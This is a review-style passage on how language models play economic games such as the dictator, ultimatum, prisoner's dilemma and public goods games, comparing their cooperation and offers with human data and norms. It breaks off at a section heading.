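# How populations of language models depart from human norms in economic games

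## The games, how people play them, and what counts as a deviation

Economic games are small decision problems with exact rules, in which the money each player earns depends on the players' choices. Economists and psychologists use them to measure cooperation, fairness and coordination. The experimenter sets the rules, pays real money and records what people do. In the early 2020s, researchers began to use large language models as players. A program describes the rules and the play so far in a text prompt, the model returns a choice, and the program calculates the payoffs. Lu, Aleta and colleagues (2024) reviewed early studies of this kind in *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* and listed low cost and fewer ethical constraints among the reasons for using models.

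A population is a set of language-model agents, from two to several hundred, whose choices affect one another's payoffs or information. The human baseline is the recorded play of people in the same game or a closely similar one. Much of the research is about whether populations of models play as people do. The answer depends on the game, the human data the researchers use, and what they count as the right way to play.

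### Eight games, from one decision to a shared stock

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives a sum such as £10 and chooses how much of it to give to a second player, who has no say. A dictator who cares only about money would keep the whole sum.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder, who can accept the split or reject it and leave both players with nothing. If both players care only about money, the responder accepts any positive offer, and the proposer, knowing this, offers as little as possible.

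In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns T and the cooperator S, with T > R > P > S. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) includes a version in which T was 600 points, R 500, P 200 and S 90. Defecting earns a player 600 instead of 500 if the other cooperates, and 200 instead of 90 if the other defects. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, they get 200 each instead of 500. Economists call a game a social dilemma when each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. Mutual defection is the Nash equilibrium here, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own.

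In the beauty contest, a larger group plays, but each player still makes a single choice. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins the prize. If the others pick at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is about 33. If the others also reason this way and pick 33, the best guess is 22. Repeating this reasoning leads to zero, the only equilibrium. The game shows how many of these steps players take and how many they expect others to take.

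The naming game is played over repeated rounds. In each round, the experimenter pairs players from the population at random, and both pick a name from a list. They earn points if the names match and lose points otherwise, and each player sees only their own recent encounters. Nobody has a reason to cheat, because any name is as good as another once everyone uses it. Researchers use the game to study how a convention forms and how many stubborn players it takes to overturn one.

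The public goods game is the prisoner's dilemma for a group, with an amount in place of a yes or no. Each player receives an endowment and decides how much of it to pay into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally among all players, whether they paid in or not. With an endowment e, a contribution cᵢ from player i, N players and a multiplier α, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, write player i's earnings as

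πᵢ = (e − cᵢ) + α(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N, with 1 < α < N.

In a public goods game with four players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, each token put in the pot becomes 1.6 tokens, and every player receives 0.4. The contributor therefore loses 0.6 tokens, while the group as a whole gains 0.6. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 20 tokens. If all four contribute everything, the pot grows from 80 tokens to 128, and each player receives 32. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the pot grows from 60 to 96, and each player receives 24. The free-rider also keeps the original 20 and ends with 44, which is 12 more than under full cooperation, while each of the others ends with 8 fewer. Contributing nothing earns a player the most whatever the others do, as long as the multiplier is smaller than the number of players.

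In the collective-risk game, a group pays into a common account over several rounds and tries to reach a target. If the group falls short, every player loses whatever they have kept, with a known probability. Suppose six players start with 40 tokens each, the target is 120, and the probability of loss is 90%. If each player pays 20, the group reaches the target and each keeps the other 20. If nobody pays, each has a 10% chance of keeping 40, which is worth 4 tokens on average. Free-riding is still tempting, but only if the others make up the difference.

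In the common-pool resource game, players take from a stock, such as fish in a lake, that regrows from whatever they leave. If a stock of 100 doubles each round up to a ceiling of 100, five players can each take 10 per round indefinitely. If one of them takes 20, the group leaves 40, and the next round starts at 80. Earlier choices therefore affect how much is available later, unlike in an ordinary public goods game. Experimenters often let players talk between rounds, and they can do the same in most of the other repeated games.

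### How people play

Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-study, the usual reference for the dictator game, put the average gift at about 28% of the stake. Some people keep everything. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a database of attempts to reproduce published results, records a reanalysis by Zhang and Ortmann (2014). They confirmed most of Engel's findings, but they found one important exception, which is that dictators give less when the rules also allow them to take money from the recipient.

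Proposers offer more when the other side can refuse. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen pooled 75 results from 37 papers on the ultimatum game in 2004 and found that proposers offered 40% of the sum on average. Responders rejected 16% of offers, and rejected less often when the offer was a larger share or the sum was larger. Teo's *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reports that responders reject offers below roughly 30% of the sum at high rates, giving up their own share to deny the proposer an unfair gain. The overall rejection rate is low partly because few proposers offer that little.

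The prisoner's dilemma has no single human cooperation rate. Gächter and colleagues held the payoff for mutual cooperation at 500 points and varied the other three payoffs across eight games that people played once, without feedback. Among British students, cooperation ranged from 28% to 49% depending on the payoffs. Among workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job market, it ranged from 40% to 60% when each person played all eight games, and from 47% to 64% when each played only one. The most robust finding was that people cooperate more when mutual cooperation pays much more than mutual defection.

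An earlier meta-study, Mengel's *Risk and Temptation* (2018), instead concluded from 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants that the risk of being the lone cooperator, measured as (P − S)/P, best explains who cooperates in one-shot games. When Gächter and colleagues reanalysed her data using only the 36 games in which T > R > P > S and mutual cooperation also yields the highest joint earnings, the effect of risk shrank from −0.255 to −0.045 and was no longer statistically significant. They caution that this result is not decisive because the sample is smaller.

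The disagreement affects any comparison with a human baseline. Lu and colleagues, for instance, cite a human cooperation rate of 37% from a meta-analysis when they discuss a model's play. A model that cooperated half the time would look unusually cooperative compared with that figure but ordinary compared with Mechanical Turk workers.

In repeated public goods games, the decline in contributions is more regular than their level. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, cite a survey of 12 experiments in which average contributions started at 40% to 60% of the endowment, but 73% of the 1,042 participants gave nothing in the last round. A common explanation is that many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others have contributed before. When they notice free-riders, they cut back because they have no other way to respond,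 so a selfish minority can bring contributions to zero even in a fairly well-meaning group.

Fehr and Gächter gave people another way to respond, by punishing each other. They had 112 students play ten rounds with punishment and ten without, using the numbers from the worked example above (groups of four, 20 tokens and a return of 0.4 per token). In the punishment rounds, players saw what each group member had contributed and could then assign them punishment points. Each point took away 10% of the target's earnings for the round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30. Selfish players would never pay to punish, so the standard theory predicts that the option changes nothing.

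Mean contributions, out of 20 tokens, were as follows.

| Groups | No punishment, all rounds | No punishment, last round | Punishment, all rounds | Punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New members every round | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Same members throughout | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

When groups stayed together, 82.5% of players gave their whole endowment in the last round in which they could punish each other, while 53% of the same people gave nothing in the last round without punishment. Contributions jumped in the first round after the experimenters introduced the option, before anyone in those groups had been penalised. Penalties were larger for players who fell further below the others' average contribution. In fixed groups, those who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than that average received 6.8 punishment points on average and lost about two-thirds of their earnings for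 the round. Even players who would not meet again paid to punish, so a wish to improve the group's future behaviour cannot fully explain the punishment.

Punishment can raise contributions and still leave a group poorer, because it costs both the punisher and the punished money. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest experiments to date. The researchers recruited 7,100 people online and varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size (2 to 20), the number of rounds (1 to 30) and whether players could chat. Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment. They measured welfare on a scale where a group scores 0 if nobody contributes and 1 if everybody gives everything, so a group of four in which three give everything and one gives nothing would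 score 0.75. Punishment lowered the average score from 0.71 to 0.63.

The effect of punishment varied widely around the average. In some settings it cut the score from 0.78 to 0.44, a 44% loss, and in others it raised the score from 0.56 to 0.80, a 43% gain. In a second, pre-registered wave of experiments, the effects ranged from a 44% loss to a 29% gain. Whether the players could communicate was the best single predictor of punishment's effect, although most of the features worked in combination.

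Even without punishment, these groups contributed an average of 73% of their endowment, compared with 19% for changing groups and 38% for fixed groups in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. Many of the online groups could chat, and in some games the endowment started in the common pot, so players had to withdraw it to keep it. A population of models that kept contributing 70% every round would deviate sharply from the human results in Fehr and Gächter's experiment but be close to the online groups' average.

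### Four yardsticks

Researchers who write that models deviate may be measuring the distance from any of four benchmarks. Two of these, the Nash equilibrium and the group's best outcome, follow from the rules of the game alone. The group's best outcome is the set of choices that gives the players the most money in total. The table shows both for players who care only about their own money.

| Game | Nash equilibrium | Group's best outcome |
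|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Give nothing | Any split; the total never changes |
| Ultimatum | Offer the minimum, accept it | Any offer that the responder accepts |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| Beauty contest | Everyone picks 0 | None; somebody always wins the prize |
| Naming game | Everyone uses the same name | Everyone uses the same name |
| Public goods | Contribute nothing | Contribute everything |
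| Collective-risk (with the numbers above) | Nobody pays, or all pay just enough | Pay just enough |
| Common-pool resource | With a known last round, take as much as possible | Leave enough for full regrowth until the end |

(The ultimatum game has further equilibria, but they rest on threats that a selfish responder would not carry out. The table shows the standard prediction.)

The other two yardsticks are human norms. A descriptive norm is what people usually do in a game, and an injunctive norm is what they think one ought to do. In the dictator game, people typically think an equal split is right but give away, on average, a little over a quarter of the money. The gap between what people do and what they think is right can widen during play. In *Cooperation of Pairs*, a repeated experiment with groups and pairs, participants held a strong norm in favour of cooperation in the first wave,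 yet their cooperation generally declined in every version of the game.

A model can match people on one measure and differ from them on another. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had groups of seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game in which they could join an institution whose members reward and punish one another. Agents running on Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta released in late 2024, contributed an average of 18.71 of 20 tokens. People contributed 18.3 in the earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues that supplied the design. The agents' contributions almost exactly matched the descriptive norm and were close to the best level for the group. But people punished more than they rewarded, with a punishment-to-reward ratio of 1.66 to 1, while the Llama agents' ratio was 0.06 to 1.

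This is a large departure from the descriptive norm, but it improves the group's earnings, at least in the short run. A reward costs the giver one token and adds one to the recipient, so the group's total stays the same. A punishment costs one token and removes three, so the group loses four. With contributions already this high, the model's habit of rewarding cost the group less than punishing would have.

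Mixing benchmarks can also make studies seem to agree when they don't. Teo surveyed 15 comparisons of models with people and found that the direction of the difference was consistent, with models being "more fair, cooperative, or Nash-converging". But these are not all the same direction, since an agent moves towards the Nash equilibrium when it picks a number near zero in the beauty contest and away from it when it shares half its money in the dictator game.

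The distinction also matters for Teo's theory, in which human play is the classical solution plus a correction that arises from people's limited capacity to calculate. The theory predicts that models will reproduce the classical solutions to familiar games without the correction, because those solutions appear in their training text. The beauty contest results fit this prediction, but by the same reasoning models should keep all the money as dictators and defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Most of the studies in Teo's survey instead found models more generous and more cooperative than people.

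### The norms people apply to models

The injunctive norm may also depend on whether a person or a model is acting. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked whether people hold a model that acts on someone's behalf to the same standard as a person. They used a method from the economists Krupka and Weber, in which participants rate how socially appropriate an action is on a four-point scale from "very inappropriate" to "very appropriate" and earn a bonus if a rating matches the most common answer among the other participants. The bonus encourages participants to report the norm they believe others share rather than their private opinion. The researchers coded the four answers as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1.

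In the first experiment, in September 2025, 1,153 people from a representative British sample rated how appropriate each of the 11 ways of splitting £10 in whole pounds was in the dictator game. Half rated splits made by a person, and the other half rated splits made by a language model to which a person had handed the decision. Both groups rated the equal split highest, so the norm in the narrow sense was the same. But participants judged every split that gave the recipient £7 or less to be less appropriate when a model made it. The gap was largest at £4 (0.21) and nearly as large at the equal split (0.20). There was no reliable difference for gifts of £8 or more.

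The second experiment, in October 2025, used the ultimatum game. A representative American sample of 1,505 people rated how appropriate it is to *reject* each possible offer. When a model did the rejecting for a person, the ratings did not differ significantly from those for a human responder, and Niszczota and Antoniou take this to mean that people do not object to machines enforcing fairness. When a model made the offer, participants rated rejecting a stingy offer as no more appropriate than if a person had made it. They rated rejecting a generous offer as more appropriate, with a gap that grew from 0.12 for an offer of 6 out of 10 to 0.17 for an offer of the whole sum. The researchers had not predicted this, and suggest that people consider excessive generosity unfair to the person whose money the model is giving away.

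These shifts are modest on a scale two points wide, and they come from two rich Western countries and games played once. They also fit poorly with how people respond to real offers. Niszczota and Antoniou cite a 2025 study by Borthakur and colleagues in which people rejected low offers from an AI more often than low offers from a person, and high offers less often. The result for high offers is the opposite of the ratings. This conflict may arise because Borthakur and colleagues recorded behaviour in a repeated game, while the ratings were judgements about a single round. But it also suggests that people's descriptive and injunctive norms differ for machines, as they do for people.

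"The human norm" is therefore a poor target unless someone specifies which norm. A model trained to reproduce human play in the dictator game as faithfully as possible would give close to £3 out of £10 on average, but participants rated a £3 gift 0.18 lower from a model than from a person. The model would match the descriptive norm and still do worse than the people it copied by the injunctive norm for models. A model that offered £8 in the ultimatum game might count as admirably prosocial compared with human proposers, but it would leave the person it acted for with £2. How closely a model matches the human baseline therefore doesn't by itself show whether it behaves well.

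Niszczota and Antoniou's participants judged a model that represented one person and dealt with another. In many group experiments, the agents represent nobody and every other player is also a model. Neither experiment asked what people would consider appropriate in that setting, and the answer could well differ, since no person gains when an agent is selfish or loses when it is generous.

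## One-shot and two-player games: models' choices set against human data

The simplest way to compare a model with people is to test it without a population. A researcher has the model make the same choice perhaps 50 or 150 times, with an empty context each time, and compares its answers with people's choices in a published experiment. In repeated games, the model plays against another model or a short program with a fixed rule. A common rule is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last choice.

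The method isolates the effect of a model, a payoff or a wording. But fifty answers from one model are repeated draws from a single player, so they are not equivalent to answers from fifty people. One-shot choices also do not show how a model adapts to others, and a program with a fixed rule cannot adapt to the model. The results describe the tendencies that agents bring into a population before they interact with its other members.

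### Early comparisons

Brookins and DeBacker ran one of the first comparisons in 2023, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5. According to Teo's survey, the model cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people, and divided money more evenly than people in the dictator game. The 37% figure came from earlier literature, so those people had not played under the same instructions as the model. GPT-3.5's cooperation rate would be nearly typical among the most cooperative Mechanical Turk workers studied by Gächter and colleagues.

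Mei and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a much larger human sample, 88,595 people who had played on MobLab, an online platform for economic games. Teo reports that the models' choices were on average statistically indistinguishable from those of a randomly chosen person, and that where they differed, the models were more generous and cooperative. This standard is lenient because human choices vary so much that a model can give the same answer every time and still fall well within the human range.

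Results differed in repeated games. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models play 1,224 games of ten rounds each. They scored each model by its own earnings, as a share of the most it could have earned. GPT-4 scored 87% in games like the prisoner's dilemma, but did worse in games where players have to coordinate even though they prefer different outcomes.

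One of these is the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players earn something only if they pick the same option. One option pays 10 to the first player and 7 to the second, and the other reverses the amounts. People often solve this by taking turns. When GPT-4 faced a program that alternated between the options, it kept choosing the one it preferred and so coordinated only half the time. It could predict the alternation from the fifth round on, but it began to take turns only when the researchers had it predict the other player's move before choosing. In an experiment with 195 people, this step also made GPT-4 coordinate better with human partners.

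The study is usually summarised as showing that models are strong in self-interested games, meaning that they earn a lot, and weak in coordination. GPT-4 earned well in the prisoner's dilemma largely by being unforgiving. If the other player defected once and then cooperated in every remaining round, GPT-4 never cooperated again. It resumed cooperating when the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes. An older model in the early literature had cooperated more than people do in a single round.

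### Cooperation from 1.5% to 71.5%

Most early studies tested a handful of models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, with 826,990 decisions across 51,906 trials. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four prisoner's dilemmas and three public goods games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number of rounds and labelled the options with neutral letters. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played against one another, copies of themselves and programs. The nine frontier models, the most capable in the study, played only against programs, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent.

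The models played similarly in games that reward coordination or calculation. Their coordination rates ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.06. The coefficient was 0.11 for strategic depth, a score from games such as the beauty contest. Cooperation rates varied more, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

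The table shows how often six of the models cooperated, in per cent.

| Model | All rounds | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected | Round 9 | Round 10 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
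| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Affonso compares these rates with the human average of 37% from Mengel's meta-analysis. Fourteen of the 25 models cooperated more often than that and eleven less often. The 37% comes from one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, while the models' rates are averages over ten games, most of them repeated. The last round allows a closer comparison, because defecting then has no later consequences. People who know when a repeated prisoner's dilemma will end typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the final round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated far more often than that, and Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating altogether.

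The averages also depend on the opponents. Opus 4.6 mostly did what the other player had just done, and its opponents had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper Anthropic model that cooperated 39.8% of the time, the figure was only 50%. If Haiku had faced opponents as cooperative as Opus's and responded to them as it did to its own, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time after the first round instead of 37%. Part of the gap between the two models may therefore come from the experiment. The experiment accounts for only part of the difference in opponents, though, because some of them were responding to the model's own play. GPT-5 Nano's average is easier to interpret, since it almost never cooperated, whatever the other player had done.

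Affonso describes a decline in cooperation over four generations of OpenAI models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini, 15.1% for GPT-4.1 Nano, 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Nano models are smaller than Mini models of the same generation, so some of these steps compare sizes rather than generations. Among the Mini models alone, cooperation still falls steeply, from 50.3% to 38.5% to 6.3%. The larger OpenAI models show no such trend, with 53.7% for GPT-4.1, 23.0% for GPT-5.3 and 48.4% for GPT-5.4.

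In Google's Flash series, by contrast, cooperation rose from 8.3% to 28.5% to 56.8%, but it was lower in Gemini 3.1 Pro (35.7%) than in Gemini 3 Pro (56.2%). Affonso concludes that the developer is the best predictor of how much a model cooperates. That holds mainly for Anthropic, whose four frontier models all fell between 69.0% and 71.5%. OpenAI's and Google's models each covered nearly the whole range below that.

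Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o with better-matched human data in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They gave the model the same payoffs that 112 people had faced in an earlier experiment by Van Leeuwen and Alger. One of the games was a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's choice before choosing. As first mover, GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time, compared with 30% for people. As second mover, it cooperated 98% of the time after the first mover had cooperated, compared with 31% for people.

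People also responded to the payoffs. Their first-mover cooperation ranged from 18% to 43% across six versions of the game, while GPT-4o's stayed between 94% and 100%. GPT-4o's choices didn't fit its stated expectations either. In one version, mutual cooperation paid 45 points each and mutual defection 15, while a lone defector earned 90 and a lone cooperator 10. GPT-4o estimated that 63% of second movers would return cooperation and that 32% would cooperate even after a defection. On those estimates, cooperating first earns an average of about 32 points and defecting first earns 39, yet GPT-4o cooperated 94% of the time.

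The researchers then ran the same tests on o3-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI models trained to reason at length before answering. Cooperation fell to nearly zero, except that these models still accepted offers in the ultimatum game. The developer, rules and payoffs were the same as for GPT-4o, so changing the model was enough to move cooperation from far above the human rate to far below it.

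Whether language models cooperate more than people therefore depends on the model, and may also depend on the game. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were more cooperative than people in particular games, but other models available at about the same time were not. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated only 19.9% of the time in Affonso's study, but agents running on the same model contributed almost everything in the public goods game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, where players could reward and punish one another.

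### Offers at different stakes

Bargaining studies from 2026 found a similar spread. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026), six models played the ultimatum game for sums from $10 to $10,000. On average, GPT-5 mini offered 7.5% of the sum, close to the equilibrium, and Llama 3.3 70B offered 44%, close to the human average. Two small models offered more than half, with Mistral 7B averaging 62% and Llama 3.2 3B averaging 68%.

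The averages hide large shifts in offers with the model's role and the stakes. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92% of $10 to another AI when it played for itself, but about 20% when it advised a person. Each tenfold increase in the stakes lowered four models' offers by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points. The stakes had no effect on GPT-5 mini's offers, and Google's Gemma 3 offered more as the sum grew.

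Araujo and Uhlig suspect that the very generous offers come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training stage in which a model learns to produce the kind of answers that people rate highly. The experiment can't confirm this because it included no model from before that stage. The models' written explanations also suggest bad reasoning. Mistral 7B, advising a person with $10, proposed giving away $9 so that the other side would be sure to accept. As a responder, though, it demanded only 47% on average, so an even split would have met its own typical minimum. Some explanations wrongly described the game as zero-sum or an overly generous split as a Nash equilibrium.

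*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) compared ten models with the participants in Andersen and colleagues' (2011) experiment in Northeast India. The stakes in that experiment ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or about 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. Polachek and colleagues asked each model 150 times under each condition, using nearly the same instructions.

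| Player | Average offer in the ultimatum game | Offered more than in the dictator game? |
|---|---|---|
| People (Andersen and colleagues) | 19% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | No |
| GPT-4o | 34% | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | Yes, except at the highest stake |
| GPT-4 | 23% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | Yes |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | No |
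| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | No |

People in this experiment offered 19%, less than half the usual 40%, probably because the instructions told them that the smallest possible offer would earn them the most if responders cared only about money. GPT-5.1 offered more than twice as much as these people, who had read the same advice, though its offer would look ordinary compared with the usual human average.

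The last column doesn't depend on a human baseline. A proposer who understands the ultimatum game should offer at least as much as in the dictator game, because the other player can refuse. Half of the models gave more in the dictator game, where the recipient has no say. Polachek and colleagues read this as a failure to distinguish the two games. If they are right, a model can make humanlike offers on average while overlooking the reason people make them.

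People offered a smaller share as the sum at stake grew, but Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model that did so consistently. Most models also offered less when the prompt gave them prior wealth, which had made no significant difference to people's offers.

### Beauty contests and fixed depth

Beauty contests provide the best evidence that models reason through more steps than people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that Alekseenko and colleagues (2025) found an average guess of about 18 for models and about 37 for people. Economists call a random pick level 0 and count each step of reasoning as one level, so a guess of 33 is level 1 and a guess of 22 is level 2. Most people play at level 1 or 2.

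Teo goes further and proposes that a model acquires a fixed depth of reasoning for each type of game during training and doesn't revise it while playing. He tested this on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

In the beauty contest, larger models mostly guessed lower, and each model's answers bunched at one or two numbers, while people's guesses spread out. But the largest model answered 44.44 at every setting, above the human average. That number is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so the model may have taken two steps of reasoning from the highest possible guess instead of from the middle. The 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.9 when Teo stored its parameters at low precision and about 44.5 at a higher precision. Because the storage format changed the guess this much, it is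 hard to regard the depth of reasoning inferred from it as a stable trait.

The evidence that depth stays fixed during play comes from a ten-round public goods game with four players. Human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size. Yet when Teo told the largest model what the others would contribute, it matched 47% to 70% of each additional token, about as much as human conditional cooperators do. He concludes that the models can respond to others but don't update their beliefs from round to round.

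Contributions may also have stayed flat because all four players in each group were copies of one model, so no minority of free-riders set off the decline seen in human groups. Conditional cooperators who start at a similar level have little reason to change their contributions, even if they update perfectly.

Teo's results for the end of the game are harder to dismiss. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, but it almost never cut its contribution in a round labeled in the prompt as the last. Akata and colleagues also found that GPT-4 didn't change its play in the final round. More capable models, however, do change their play. In Affonso's data, GPT-4.1's cooperation rate fell from 47.1% in round 9 to 1.5% in round 10. Teo acknowledges that larger models may be able to reason backwards from the end, so the claim of fixed depth applies at most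 to the small and mid-sized models he tested.

### Retrieved solutions or trained habits

Teo's broader theory of why models and people differ builds on bounded rationality, an idea that the economist Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s: people rely on shortcuts because they can't carry out every calculation that classical theory expects. Teo writes a person's choice as

y_human = y_strategic + δ,

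where y_strategic is the classical solution and δ is the correction.

For a standard game, a model can retrieve a worked solution from the textbooks, research papers and exam answers in its training text. It therefore doesn't face the limits that people do, and its choice matches the strategic prediction (y_LLM = y_strategic). In an unfamiliar game, the model would have to calculate, and its errors would follow a different pattern from human ones.

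Teo anticipates two objections. The first is that a prompt can easily make a model act fair-minded or loss-averse. He replies that the model is still retrieving examples of human behaviour from its training text. The second is that reasoning models clearly do calculate. Teo accepts this but argues that their errors should differ from people's, because they are limited by computing budget and the length of text they can process, while people are limited by factors such as working memory, emotion and attention.

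Teo's theory that models retrieve textbook solutions largely fits the behaviour of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 Nano and o3-mini, but not that of GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.6. The classical solution to a prisoner's dilemma with a known end is to defect in every round. This result is so well known that all 25 models in Affonso's study probably encountered it in training, so retrieval alone can't explain why their cooperation ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. Extending the theory to say that cooperative models retrieve human behaviour instead would make it fit almost any result, and would still not explain why GPT-4o cooperated three times as often as people.

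The theory's explanation of human behavior also has a problem. In the dictator game, it takes no calculation to see that keeping everything pays the most, yet people give away more than a quarter. The proposers in Andersen and colleagues' experiment had read the classical solution in their instructions and still offered 19%. Reading it may have lowered their offers, but limited computation can hardly explain why they still offered that much. Concern for fairness, or fear that others care about it, is a simpler explanation.

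The rival explanation is alignment training, the stages that turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant. Affonso suggests that models play similarly in games that require calculation because they learn logic and mathematics from similar text, while their cooperation depends on each developer's later training. This explanation fits the overall pattern better than retrieval does. It also fits the models' written reasoning, in which Claude Opus 4.6 used the word "fairness" 4.7 times per 1,000 words and GPT-5 Nano used it 0.2 times.

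The most direct evidence comes from Teo's own experiments, which compared Qwen models before and after instruction tuning, a form of assistant training. The tuned versions contributed more in the first round, and tuning had a larger effect on first-round contributions than any other setting he varied. The comparison is imperfect because the untuned models received a differently worded prompt that ended mid-sentence for them to complete.

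Alignment training can't push all models equally towards kindness, since GPT-5 Nano is also an assistant. Training for reasoning may make models less kind, as the results for o3-mini and o4-mini suggest, and reasoning models also tend to free-ride in groups. Reasoning before answering seems to matter less. When Affonso compared two models with and without their thinking mode, cooperation barely changed, from 39.8% to 39.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 28.5% to 26.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Developers seldom publish enough about their training to settle the question, and Affonso notes that observing finished models can't identify the cause.

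### Testing for memorised play

Teo proposes four tests to distinguish a humanlike correction from other deviations.

- **Context.** A humanlike deviation should vary with features such as the stakes, the framing and how identifiable the opponent is.
- **Asymmetry.** The deviations should lean in the direction that a known human bias predicts, with a skewness above 0.5 in absolute value.
- **Dependence on the past.** In repeated games, people's choices should depend on their own previous choices even after accounting for the state of the game, and models' choices should not.
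- **Rewording.** Across five or more paraphrases of the same game, people's deviations should stay stable (a coefficient of variation below 0.2), while those of a model that retrieves its answers should shift.

GPT-4 kept defecting after the other player had defected, under almost all the changes that Akata and colleagues made to the option labels, the units and the cover story. This counts against the prediction about rewording. GPT-4's choice in the tenth round could also depend on a single defection in the first. It is unclear whether this counts as dependence on the past, because if a researcher includes the full history in the "state of the game", there is no further dependence to measure.

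Teo also proposes using games whose solutions no model could have memorised, and first searching large public training datasets to confirm that the games' rules and payoffs don't appear there. The comparisons with human data have used standard games instead. Affonso replaced the words "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters, but one of the prisoner's dilemmas still used the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

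Memorised text can also push a model towards human play. In one of the reasoning records that Polachek and colleagues published, DeepSeek-R1 wrote, "I remember from studies that people don't always act purely rationally", and recalled that proposers often offer 30% to 40%. An offer of 40% in the standard game could therefore reflect either caution about rejection or a remembered average. Araujo and Uhlig, however, judged from the explanations of the models they tested that copying from the experimental literature played little or no role.

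## Groups of language models in repeated social dilemmas

In a repeated group game, agents choose knowing what the others did in earlier rounds. One free-rider can therefore bring down everyone's contributions, as often happens among people. In 2025 and 2026, several research teams looked for such effects in groups of two to twenty agents, with payoffs fixed in advance. They compared the agents with people in published studies, so no people played under the agents' instructions.

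### What an agent sees, and how a program reads its choice

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so each prompt has to contain whatever the agent should remember. In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, the prompt repeats the rules and gives the round number, the agent's earnings so far, and its choices, stated reasons and results from the last five rounds. It also lists what the other agents contributed, earned and received in rewards and punishments. The program renumbers those agents every round, so an agent can see that somebody gave 5 tokens but can't track that player across rounds. The model answers in a fixed format, with one field for its reasons and another for a number, and the program reads the number.

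Other designs show agents less of the game's history. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) told each agent only how many group members had cooperated in the previous round and what that agent had earned. Their program searched the answer for "Option A" or "Option B" and passed anything longer to GPT-4o to identify the choice. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed agents the last three rounds and let them state a probability for each action. The program then drew an action from those probabilities, because models are poor at choosing randomly.

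### Reasoning and giving

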